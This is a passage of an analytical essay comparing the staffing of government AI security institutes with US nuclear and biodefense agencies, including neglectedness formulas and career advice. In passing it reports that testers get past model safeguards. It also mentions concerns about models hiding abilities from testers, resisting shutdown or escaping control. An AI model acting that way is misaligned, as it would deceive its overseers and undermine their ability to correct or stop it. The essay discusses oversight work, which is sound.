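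A permanent basis in law might help. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved Representative Obernolte's bill to provide one. But lawmakers can also use legislation to micromanage an agency. NNSA has a workforce of 60,000 and has had a firm legal basis for a quarter of a century, yet a bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in 2026 would restrict its administrator's travel money until the agency reached milestones on two construction projects.

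Fukuyama refuses to use results as a measure of government quality because governments don't produce them alone. For example, American research in the 1960s found that children's school results depended much more on their families and friends than on what the schools spent. Public services are also hard to measure, and an agency that knows how it is measured may work to improve the number instead of the service.

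Other scholars disagree and would judge a state by what it produces. The World Bank's *How can we measure state capacity?* counts Robert Rotberg and Craig Boardman among them. They have a point, since an agency that never looks at results can't tell whether its last hundred recruits did any good. But the results that matter here are disasters that don't happen. The world has avoided nuclear war since 1945, and nobody knows how much of that is due to NNSA's inspectors, its warheads or luck.

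Counting completed work isn't much better. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the American center had completed more than 40 model evaluations by May 2026. The British institute, with over three times the staff, had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. The two bodies probably count different things, since otherwise the American center would be several times more productive per employee. An evaluation can be an automated run on a downloaded Chinese model or months of work with biologists and the company's engineers.

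Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on measuring governance* (2013) notes that several of his critics also fault him for concentrating on governments and ignoring the rules that private actors make and enforce. This omission might be minor for schools or tax offices, but it is large for AI, because the companies decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Even if a government institute found every serious fault in a model, the public would be no safer unless the company fixed them.

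### What a headcount leaves out

The most obvious omission is legal power. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that the British institute had found ways around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, before their public launch, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The exchange appears in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The minister agreed that the institute had tested both models before launch. The peer wanted the institute to have the power to delay or prevent a release, which no amount of hiring would give it. (Anthropic may have fixed some of the faults first, and no current model is free of them, so a release after a bad test result isn't necessarily reckless.)

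The government sees the institute's job differently. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says the institute's role is to build evidence about the risks and inform government decisions, and most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke much more urgently in late November about the need for humans to keep control of AI. Even so, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent testing. The institute can't require cooperation, as the nuclear inspectors in Vienna can.

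Access to models has improved without any new law. In May 2024 a committee of British MPs praised the institute's growing team but expressed "major concern" that it couldn't get developers' future models, as Research Professional News reported. Two years later both institutes routinely test models before release. The American center's agreements waive companies' usual terms of service so that its staff can attack the models, and developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. In May 2026 the center announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which also allow tests in classified settings.

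This kind of access can add more capacity than extra staff. A tester who has to defeat a model's refusals before asking about nerve agents may need days to do it. With the safeguards off, the same person can immediately start measuring what the model knows. But a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it, which would suddenly reduce the institute's capacity without changing its headcount.

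Equipment matters too, and in the nuclear field it may matter more than people. GAO reported that NNSA's plan for the next 20 years lists 46 investments in scientific facilities, including lasers, research reactors and machines that photograph the inside of an explosion. In 2022 NNSA warned that without such a plan it might lack some needed capability in the late 2030s. Hiring another physicist doesn't help if the X-ray machine needed for an experiment is broken. AI testers need much less, mainly computing power and access to the model. The British institute has priority access to government supercomputers, so it is better equipped than one would guess from its staff numbers.

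In an emergency, ASPR can call on its several thousand part-time disaster responders. The AI institutes have no reserve on that scale. The closest British equivalent may be the 400 or more civil servants who have taken a course on advanced AI that Wallich helped to develop, though the course alone doesn't qualify them to test AI systems.

Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or four to five people before holidays and illness. Ten such desks would need about 45 people, nearly everyone at the American center. Whether the AI institutes could staff an emergency is now a practical question. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on October 22, 2026, governments and companies took websites offline after AI models discovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web relies on. Cyber security agencies,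 which are much larger than the AI institutes, do most of the work in an emergency like that. But they may need advice on what the models can do next, and the few people who can give it are also supposed to be testing the next release.

A very small staff also depends heavily on individuals. If the American center lost its only two specialists in some branch of biology, that part of its work would stop.

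### Nuclear and biological experts on loan

The American center makes up for some of this by drawing on other agencies. In November 2024 it created the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies.

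The members develop tests together, assess risks and take part in red-team exercises. Their subjects include nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and cyber security, as well as critical infrastructure and conventional weapons. The findings go to the parts of the government that need them.

The reason for borrowing experts is clearest in the nuclear case. If a model confidently answers a question about bomb design, an AI researcher can't tell whether the answer would help anyone, because the facts needed to judge it are secret. The government already employs thousands of weapons scientists who can tell, so it would make no sense for the center to hire its own and get security clearances for them for a few weeks of work a year. Much the same is true of people who have handled dangerous pathogens.

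This undermines the argument's second premise, that the three counts measure separate workforces of the same kind. When a weapons scientist spends a month checking a model's answers, that month is AI safety work, but the scientist stays in the nuclear count. Nobody publishes how much time the taskforce's members give. If each of the ten laboratories lent the equivalent of two full-time people, the center's effective staff would grow by 20, or 40 percent, while the nuclear complex would lose only a tiny share of its own.

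Borrowed staff have other jobs and managers, and their own agencies may want them back in a crisis. They are also experts in older dangers. A virologist can judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus is sound, but has no special insight into whether the model is hiding its abilities from testers or would resist being switched off. Nuclear laboratories have no spare departments to study those questions, and most of the people who study them work for AI companies, universities and nonprofit groups. The center has agreements with some of the outside groups, including METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own.

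### Speed and breadth

Someone worried about AI could accept all of these adjustments and still say that the institutes are far too small, because their work is unusually broad and changes unusually fast.

NNSA has seven multiyear warhead modernization programs under way. A warhead that passes inspection in spring has only aged slightly by autumn. An AI institute has to test models from several companies for help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, skill at manipulating people, and signs that a system might escape control. It has to start again when the companies release new models. Testing before release is not enough, because some problems appear only when businesses and government departments start using a system. Wallich complains that the testing lags behind.

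Governments also have less and less time to respond. The AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of closed models, which companies run on their own computers, with those of open models, which anyone can download and alter. Two recent open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. So if testers find a dangerous ability in a new closed model, criminals may be able to get something similar, with the safeguards removed, in less than half a year. A government can hardly advertise a job, check the applicant's background and get the new employee started in that time.

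In a letter that Burnham cited on November 30, the institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though it said it was "highly uncertain". It also said that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The government responded by giving the institute more work. It must publish proposals for international standards, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries and to AI companies.

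The October budget package included an extra £120 million for the institute, on top of about £66 million a year. If the new money lasts three years and half of it pays for staff at £150,000 each a year, the institute could add about 130 people. That would cut Britain's nuclear-to-AI ratio from about 50 to 1 to about 30 to 1.

There are reasons for caution about the institute's own view of whether 300 people would be enough. Any agency has an interest in describing its subject as urgent, as the nuclear contractors do when they estimate how many scientists they need. Software also does much of the testing, so testing twice as many models doesn't require twice as many people. And some of what worries the institute is a lack of knowledge. If nobody knows how to make a very capable system safe, more testers will be of limited use, because they will mostly confirm that it is unsafe.

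Even so, there is a good case for larger institutes, especially in the United States, where about 50 people have seventeen assigned tasks as well as new models to test. The case rests on the amount of work and the time available, not on the nuclear ratio. The best evidence for it would be a list of tests that the institutes wanted to run before a model's release but couldn't because they had too few people.

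## Whether one more expert is worth more in a smaller workforce

People also use the staff numbers to give career advice. They argue that an engineer would hardly change what a nuclear complex of 60,000 people can do but could matter a great deal at an AI institute with 100 technical staff. The usual word for this is neglectedness, meaning how little labor or money a problem receives relative to its size.

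The argument is that the first people to work on a problem choose the most useful tasks they can manage, and later arrivals take what is left, so each of them achieves somewhat less. An institute with ten testers would probably have them test the most widely used AI models for the most dangerous kinds of help those models could give. A hundredth tester might work on a model that few people use, or repeat a test whose result was probably right the first time.

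Most people who think about these questions accept that returns fall in this way, but they disagree about how fast they fall and whose work counts towards the total. Someone with a job offer also has to ask who would get the job if they turned it down.

### A formula for the extra good done

Marginal value is the extra good done by adding one more worker to those already there. A simple formula for it is:

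marginal value = k ÷ N^h

N is the number of people already working on the problem. k combines the problem's importance and tractability, so it is high if solving the problem would do a lot of good and work on it tends to succeed. The exponent h sets how fast returns fall as N grows. If h is 0, the thousandth worker adds as much as the first. If h is 1, doubling the workforce halves what the next person adds. If h is 0.5, the workforce has to quadruple to have the same effect.

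The case of h = 1 comes largely from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), he considered research problems that might be easy or extremely hard. If nobody knows whether a problem will take ten years of work or ten thousand, each doubling of effort adds roughly the same chance of solving it, so the expected benefit grows with the logarithm of the effort.

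In a later post, Cotton-Barratt extended this to whole fields that contain many different problems. He proposed a "law of logarithmic returns", which he meant as a good first approximation, like Moore's law. If N people work in a field, total progress is k × ln(N) plus a constant, where ln is the natural logarithm, so one more person adds about k ÷ N. Under this law, growing from 100 people to 200 brings as much progress as growing from 60,800 to 121,600, so the average newcomer contributes 608 times as much in the smaller field.

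The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had inferred the same law in 1978 from the pace of scientific discovery. He observed that major discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially, which is the pattern that logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt added the example of new drugs, which American regulators had approved at a fairly steady rate despite exponential growth in research spending, though he acknowledged that there might be other reasons for this.

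He also expected the law to fail at the very start of a field, when returns may be higher, and near its end, when they may be lower. One study he cites, by Roland Wagner-Döbler, found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, and with its square root in new ones. If progress grows with the square root of N, the slope is proportional to 1/√N, which gives h = 0.5. Cotton-Barratt wasn't sure that counting first-rate contributors measures progress well, so this is thin evidence for the lower value of h. But AI safety is a new field, and it would be wrong to assume without checking that the rule for mature fields applies.

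80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, uses a closely related method that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving first created. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks marginal value into three parts:

- Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
- Solvability is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve.
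- Neglectedness depends on how many people or dollars the problem already has.

Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra person. When h = 1, k is scale times solvability, apart from a constant. Suppose doubling the effort on a problem would solve 1 percent of it. One more person would then solve about 0.014 percent if 100 people already work on the problem, and about 0.000024 percent if 60,800 do. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely do fall logarithmically.

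Nobody has measured h for nuclear security or AI safety. Economists have tried to measure how returns to research fall in other fields, and the survey *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes the choices this involves. They can count inputs in dollars or full-time researchers, and outputs in patents or productivity. Some divide the growth rate of outputs by the growth rate of inputs, while others fit a curve to the data. AI safety has good data on neither inputs nor outputs, and patent counts would not include averted disasters.

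Whether computer chip researchers have become less productive depends on how output is measured. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* cites economic research which found that doubling the density of chips at the historical rate takes over 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The average researcher now contributes about an eighteenth as much to a doubling, but adds far more transistors than their predecessors did, because every doubling adds more transistors than the one before.

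### The numbers when the problems are equally important

If k is the same for every field, an expert who joins 100 AI testers adds 608 times as much as one who joins NNSA's 60,800 people when h = 1, and about 25 times as much (the square root of 608) when h = 0.5. Disagreement about h, or how fast returns fall, can therefore change the answer by a factor of about 25, and there is little evidence to settle it.

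Compared with BARDA's 268 posts, the AI expert's advantage is only 2.7 times with h = 1 and 1.6 times with h = 0.5.

Each of these factors is also how many times higher k must be in the larger field for one more expert there to add as much. If k were 25 times as high for nuclear work as for AI work, the two experts would add the same amount at h = 0.5, but the AI expert would still add 24 times as much at h = 1. If biodefense were just three times as important or as tractable as AI safety, the new BARDA official would do more good than the AI expert at either value of h.

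It is unclear whether k could differ by that much. On 80,000 Hours' scale, solvability alone runs from 0.01 percent of a problem to 100 percent, a range of 10,000. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues for a much narrower range. A hundredfold difference in tractability would be enough to cancel the factor of 25 and both BARDA factors, but it wouldn't cancel a factor of 608 by itself.

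People also disagree about importance. At a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent on average, according to 80,000 Hours. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent. The estimates for this one part of k differed eightfold even though the two groups had been discussing the question with each other. Both groups might give higher numbers today, because AI has advanced quickly since then. Two people who agree on every headcount and every value of h could still disagree about whether BARDA or the AI institute needs the next expert more.

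### Counting everyone who works on the problem

A bigger problem with the factor of 608 is that it sets N at 100, which is too low. Safety teams at AI companies, and many more researchers at universities and nonprofit groups, work on the same tasks as government testers. If a company's own staff have already found a flaw, the government gains less by finding it again.

Estimates of the size of the whole AI safety field have risen quickly. In 2023, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* estimated that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, with a likely range of 200 to 1,000. It also estimated, with low confidence, that about 800 more worked in supporting roles. A 2025 analysis estimated 1,100 full-time equivalents, about 600 of them technical. 80,000 Hours thinks that figure is too low because the analysis counted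 only organizations that describe their work as AI safety. It estimates that "a few thousand" people now focus on the most important risks.

The figure of 1,100 looks low. It includes only 75 people at Britain's institute, which has at least 100 technical staff alone, and only 85 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. But some of the other entries are probably too high, since a university center may study topics such as AI and art as well as catastrophic risks from AI. A figure of 3,000 is a reasonable reading of "a few thousand", though nobody has published a list of names to support it.

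The nuclear N, by contrast, is too high. Most of NNSA's 60,800 people build or maintain weapons, and a newcomer who wants to prevent nuclear disasters isn't competing with them for tasks. The estimate of 6,000 people in nonproliferation is closer to the right N. The table shows how these corrections change the AI expert's advantage, still assuming equal k.

| Nuclear or biodefense workforce | AI workforce | Factor if h = 1 | Factor if h = 0.5 |
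|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA, 60,800 | UK institute's technical staff, 100 | 608 | 25 |
| NNSA, 60,800 | AI safety worldwide, 1,100 | 55 | 7.4 |
| NNSA, 60,800 | AI safety worldwide, 3,000 | 20 | 4.5 |
| NNSA nonproliferation, 6,000 | AI safety worldwide, 1,100 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| NNSA nonproliferation, 6,000 | AI safety worldwide, 3,000 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| US biodefense specialists, 2,600 | AI safety worldwide, 1,100 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
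| US biodefense specialists, 2,600 | AI safety worldwide, 3,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With 3,000 AI safety workers, the AI expert's advantage over the nonproliferation expert is at most a factor of two, and the biodefense expert is very slightly ahead of the AI expert. These rows are somewhat biased against AI, because its count covers all kinds of employers worldwide, while the other two cover only American government programs. Including the nuclear inspectors in Vienna, other countries' programs and private arms control groups would raise the nuclear N, perhaps by several thousand, and including vaccine firms and universities would raise the biodefense N. Even so, it's hard to get back to a factor near 608 without counting weapons builders.

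80,000 Hours compares AI safety with other fields, noting that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees and the World Health Organization has more than 8,000. These comparisons suggest that AI safety is neglected relative to conservation or public health, but they don't show that it is neglected relative to nuclear nonproliferation.

Government testing could be treated as a separate job, on the grounds that only government staff can see classified information and publish findings without a commercial interest. N would then be about 100, but k would also have to cover only government testing, which is one part of making AI safe. Nuclear work would have to be divided in the same way. The international nuclear inspectorate has fewer than 300 inspectors, and a single office within it may have a dozen. 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person could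 make almost any problem look pressing by redrawing its boundaries.

The choice of N also affects how soon the advantage would disappear. Britain's extra £120 million might let its institute grow from about 175 people to about 305. At h = 1, the next recruit after that growth would add 43 percent less than one hired today if N is the institute's staff, but 4 percent less if N is the 3,000 people worldwide.

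A further correction favors AI, because Cotton-Barratt's law concerns all the resources a field has ever used, not only its current staff. If NNSA has averaged 50,000 people since 2000, they have put in about 1.3 million years of work, while the British institute's technical staff have put in perhaps 200, a ratio of 6,500 to 1. However, a lot of nuclear work doesn't accumulate. For example, guards have to protect the plutonium every night. Some AI work doesn't accumulate either, since a test of a model loses much of its value when the company withdraws the model. For work of this kind, current staff numbers are the better measure.

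The other correction concerns BARDA, whose 268 staff direct the work of many more people at private firms. 80,000 Hours scores a problem on both money and staff, and uses whichever score makes it look more crowded. It counts $100,000 a year as one full-time worker, so BARDA's $1,900 million for development and BioShield would count as 19,000 workers, and the British institute's budget of about $88 million as 880. With those counts, the AI expert's advantage over one at BARDA rises from 2.7 to about 22 at h = 1, and from 1.6 to 4.6 at h = 0.5. This compares only two agencies, and adding the AI companies' own spending on safety would shrink the gap again.

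### Small teams and idle testers

Returns may not fall in a very small team. Suppose an institute can't judge a new AI model properly without a biologist, a chemist, a hacker, a statistician and an engineer to run the tests. The first four specialists produce an incomplete report, and the fifth makes it usable. In the formula, h is negative over that range, so each recruit adds more than the last.

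80,000 Hours accepts that returns might rise at very small scales, though it isn't sure, and thinks this is more likely within an organization than across a whole field. That seems right, because the AI safety field has had people in most of the obvious specialisms for some years, but a particular institute may not have them. The American center has roughly 50 people in six teams, or about eight each, and some teams may well lack someone they need.

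This helps the case for expanding a small institute by twenty people at once. Its implications for one applicant are less clear. If five people are necessary and only three are in place, the fourth achieves nothing until a fifth arrives. But nobody knows in advance who will complete the team, so it's reasonable to give each of the five a fifth of the credit. In practice, it helps a candidate to ask which specialists the team is missing.

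Extra staff can also have nothing useful to do. If a company gives testers two weeks with an unreleased model and a limited amount of computing power, the eleventh tester may spend most of that time waiting for the first ten. A tester whose findings can't delay a release depends on the company to act on them. In both cases, k is low for reasons unrelated to how many people work on the problem, and the best next step may be to negotiate better access.

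This objection is weaker for the British institute than for the American center. The British institute offers recruits early access to several companies' models and "ample compute", and companies fix some of the flaws it reports. The American center also gets early access but has far less money to use it. Staff have to negotiate these arrangements, so one more person might get the institute a third week.

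### Critics of the framework

The formula is a shortcut for people who can't estimate the value of an extra worker directly. Michael Dickens, a writer on charity research, argued in *Evaluation Frameworks* (2016) that people use it too often. He pointed out that importance, neglectedness and tractability describe problems, while donors usually choose between solutions, such as handing out deworming pills or lobbying for an immigration bill. A donor who picks a neglected problem can find no good solutions to it and miss an excellent, unfunded solution to a crowded one.

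He proposed estimating what a solution has achieved so far, adjusting for the strength of the evidence, and then asking whether the next dollar will achieve as much as the earlier ones. For the jobs here, that would mean asking how many serious flaws companies have fixed per British tester, or how many dangerous radiation sources NNSA has removed from hospitals per employee. The nuclear program would probably have the better evidence, because machines removed from hospitals are easy to count.

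80,000 Hours replied in the comments that it largely agreed, and recommended direct estimates where a solution has a track record. But it defended starting from problems when choosing a career, because organizations change what they do and someone who knows a field well can move to a better project within it. A tester who joins an AI institute for one kind of work may be doing something else in two years, so the promise of the whole field matters more than that of the current project. This is a good argument for a 25-year-old, but it's less convincing for a specialist choosing between two particular posts, who can ask both employers what the job involves.

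A more technical criticism of the 80,000 Hours method is that anyone who can fill in all three of its parts has already estimated the marginal value of an extra worker, and could have skipped the headcount. The parts are the good done per percent of the problem solved, the percent solved per percent increase in effort, and the percent increase in effort per extra worker. Multiplying them cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra worker. A worse problem is that people who fill in only the headcount, because it's the easy part, may think they have learned more than they have.

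The usual defense of using headcounts is that they break a hard question into easier ones. Few people could guess how much safer one more AI tester would make the world, but somewhat more could guess what the British institute would achieve if it doubled in size, because they can picture which tests it would add. Dividing by the headcount then turns that guess into an estimate for one tester. This is a sensible use of headcounts, but an argument that only cites the nuclear ratio omits the most difficult step, which is estimating the effect of doubling.

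Neglectedness is also poor evidence if people have neglected a problem for a good reason. 80,000 Hours makes this point and gives the example of aging, a huge problem with few researchers, partly because many scientists think it is too hard. Government AI institutes are probably small partly because governments were slow to notice the danger, which is a bad reason. They are probably also small because companies hold the models, the computing power and most of the expertise, which is a reason to expect less from each recruit.

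### What happens if someone turns the job down

The calculations so far assume that each new worker adds one to N. But if one candidate refuses a job, the employer usually hires another, so N is the same either way. In that case, the first candidate's acceptance adds only the difference between what the two candidates would contribute.

Suppose a post is worth V to the world with a good person in it. There is a probability p that it stays empty if this person declines, and otherwise the runner-up does a fraction r of what this person would have done. The good that comes from accepting is:

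V × [1 − (1 − p) × r], minus the cost of training, minus the good this person would have done elsewhere

With a 10 percent chance of an empty post and a runner-up who is 90 percent as good, the bracket comes to 0.19. With an 80 percent chance, it comes to 0.82. Replaceability can therefore change the answer by a factor of more than four, which is as large as most of the corrected factors in the table. (In a field with more applicants than jobs, p is low and r is high. In a field short of people, the reverse is true.)

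The bracket can also be too pessimistic. A runner-up who loses one AI safety job may get another, in which case the field still gains a worker, but in a different job. That depends on whether jobs or people are scarce, which varies by seniority in AI safety. A first-rate graduate is easier to replace than a good research manager, because many training fellowships for AI safety researchers accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, while organizations struggle to find experienced people to supervise beginners.

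This person might have done a lot of good elsewhere. Todd (2024) reported in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* that the number of AI safety staff rose partly because people and organizations moved over from other work. If a biosecurity researcher becomes an AI policy analyst, biosecurity loses an expert. And if an AI company's safety researcher joins a government institute, the worldwide N doesn't change. The move may still be valuable, because the government gets someone who knows how the company works, but the formula doesn't measure that.

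The value of another expert also depends on how soon the work is needed. Cotton-Barratt notes that research which doesn't happen now will probably happen later, so the value of doing it now is mostly the value of having it sooner. The number of technical AI safety researchers has been growing by about a fifth a year, which would double it in less than four years. Much of what a new evaluator does in 2026 would otherwise be done by someone in 2028 or 2029. People who expect dangerous AI systems before then will therefore value a recruit today far more than people who expect decades of gradual progress.

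### Four job offers

If a new graduate turns down an offer to design warhead parts at one of the American nuclear laboratories, the laboratory will probably fill the post before long. The laboratories recruit steadily and have students and postdoctoral researchers on site to choose from. A graduate who accepts will contribute little at first, since they will need a security clearance and years of training by older colleagues. Of the four cases, this is the weakest for thinking that one person matters, because the workforce numbers 60,800 and a successor is easy to find.

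An experienced warhead engineer is harder to replace, because so many of the contractors' staff are new that people with twenty years in the nuclear complex are scarce. These veterans also teach the others. The high N doesn't reflect this, because it counts a veteran and a trainee as one person each. People disagree about whether the engineer's work does any good. A critic of nuclear weapons may think that k is negative for a new warhead, in which case a high N means that each extra designer does less harm. A defender of deterrence will see a shortage of skilled people in a job the country can't do without.

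Unlike most recruits, a nonproliferation specialist may be joining a program that is about to shrink. NNSA has requested a 10 percent cut to nonproliferation work outside emergency response. If staff fell by the same share, the formula would make each remaining worker about 11 percent more valuable at h = 1 and 5 percent more valuable at h = 0.5. These are small changes, but cuts are rarely spread evenly. If a cut removes the only two people who understand a particular country's enrichment plants, the loss is much greater than the average suggests.

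For someone outside the program, this makes a new post less likely and competition for it tougher, because laid-off specialists will apply too. For someone inside, it is a reason to stay, since a manager under pressure to save money might not replace them. The specialist's alternative job also matters. A physicist who moves from warhead design to nonproliferation leaves a job that the laboratory has the money to fill.

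BARDA's budget keeps its number of posts steady, so a new program manager normally replaces one who has left. The hire doesn't increase N, so its value depends on how much better the new manager is than the next candidate. BARDA wants people who understand both drug development and government contracts, and few do. Most of ASPR's staff are in senior grades that in 2025 paid from about $120,000 to $195,000 in the Washington area. A senior scientist at a drug company could often earn more, so the best candidates may well decline. Those who accept might be leaving work on a new antibiotic, or possibly on a vaccine that BARDA is paying for.

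The value of one more AI evaluator depends a great deal on the country. The American center in Washington had a small staff in both January and October 2026, but its need for applicants changed. In the winter of 2025–26 it was so short of candidates that a qualified applicant would have been very hard to replace. By the end of September 2026 it wasn't hiring, so an expert who would have been worth a lot in January could add nothing in October.

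The AI Security Institute in London is more welcoming. Its *Expression of Interest* invites researchers whose ideas don't fit any of its current teams to get in touch about controlling and investigating future AI agents. It describes no fixed vacancy, and the institute promises only to contact people if a suitable role comes up, so they may wait a long time. Hiring someone this way comes close to adding a person to the workforce. If the institute creates a post around one researcher's idea and that researcher declines, the work may not get done because there may be no runner-up.

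Most of the institute's offers are between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, a little over half of the salary is base pay, and the rest is an allowance for technical skill. The institute also contributes 28.97 percent of base pay to a pension. At the top level, this adds about £21,600 and brings the cost before payroll tax to nearly £167,000 (about $222,000), almost exactly what ASPR pays for its average employee. A government can hire a leading AI researcher cheaply this way, if the researcher will accept a small fraction of what a company would pay.

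Training and turnover reduce the benefit of hiring another expert. If an evaluator stays for two years and spends six months getting a security clearance and learning the work, a quarter of the stay is lost, and the training also takes up some of a senior colleague's time. The overall benefit also depends heavily on whether the evaluator came from an AI company's safety team or its advertising business, since leaving the safety team reduces the safety work done there.

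### When the nuclear or biodefense expert does more good

The best case against the AI job is probably the BARDA manager, who decides how other people spend money. BioShield has 17 active programs and $850 million a year, or about $50 million per program. Suppose the manager of one program is slightly better than the runner-up and notices a failing product early enough to save 2 percent of the program's money for something useful. That is worth $1 million a year, more than four times the average cost of an ASPR employee. Even if someone else would certainly take the job, the manager could do a great deal of good by being better at it.

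These calculations assume that the manager has substantial influence. Several officials share most large decisions, and contracts limit what any of them can change. The cuts proposed for 2027 would also leave the same staff with about a quarter less money to direct. But even a manager with a tenth of the influence assumed here would recover nearly half the cost of the post from this kind of saving alone, not counting any vaccine that worked because of the manager's work.

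An AI evaluator can have the same kind of influence, because persuading a large company to fix a flaw affects millions of users and a product worth billions of dollars. But the evaluator has to persuade the company, while a BARDA manager can stop the next payment.

Another advantage of nuclear nonproliferation is that people know how to do much of it. Replacing a hospital's cesium blood irradiator permanently removes the danger from that machine, and the methods for removing highly enriched uranium from civilian reactors are just as well understood. No one has the same assurance that the methods for making much more capable AI systems safe will work. On 80,000 Hours' scale, a problem where doubling the effort solves 10 percent and one where it solves 1 percent differ by a factor of ten. That would outweigh every factor in the table that compares AI safety worldwide with nonproliferation or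 biodefense.

It doesn't follow that nonproliferation has the higher k. A stolen cesium source could contaminate part of a city, while the people who worry most about AI fear that humans will lose control entirely. A small chance of preventing that may be worth more than certain progress against dirty bombs. New fields can also have easy, useful projects that nobody has tried yet. The British testers have found gaps in leading models, which suggests that they still have useful work to do.

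For many people, the deciding factor will be what they are good at. 80,000 Hours claims that the best performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as typical performers. If that is even roughly right, ability matters more than whether someone has 6,000 colleagues or 3,000. A virologist with fifteen years in high-containment laboratories would probably be an outstanding biodefense official and, after a lot of retraining, an average AI researcher. They could also help AI testers for a few weeks a year without leaving biodefense.
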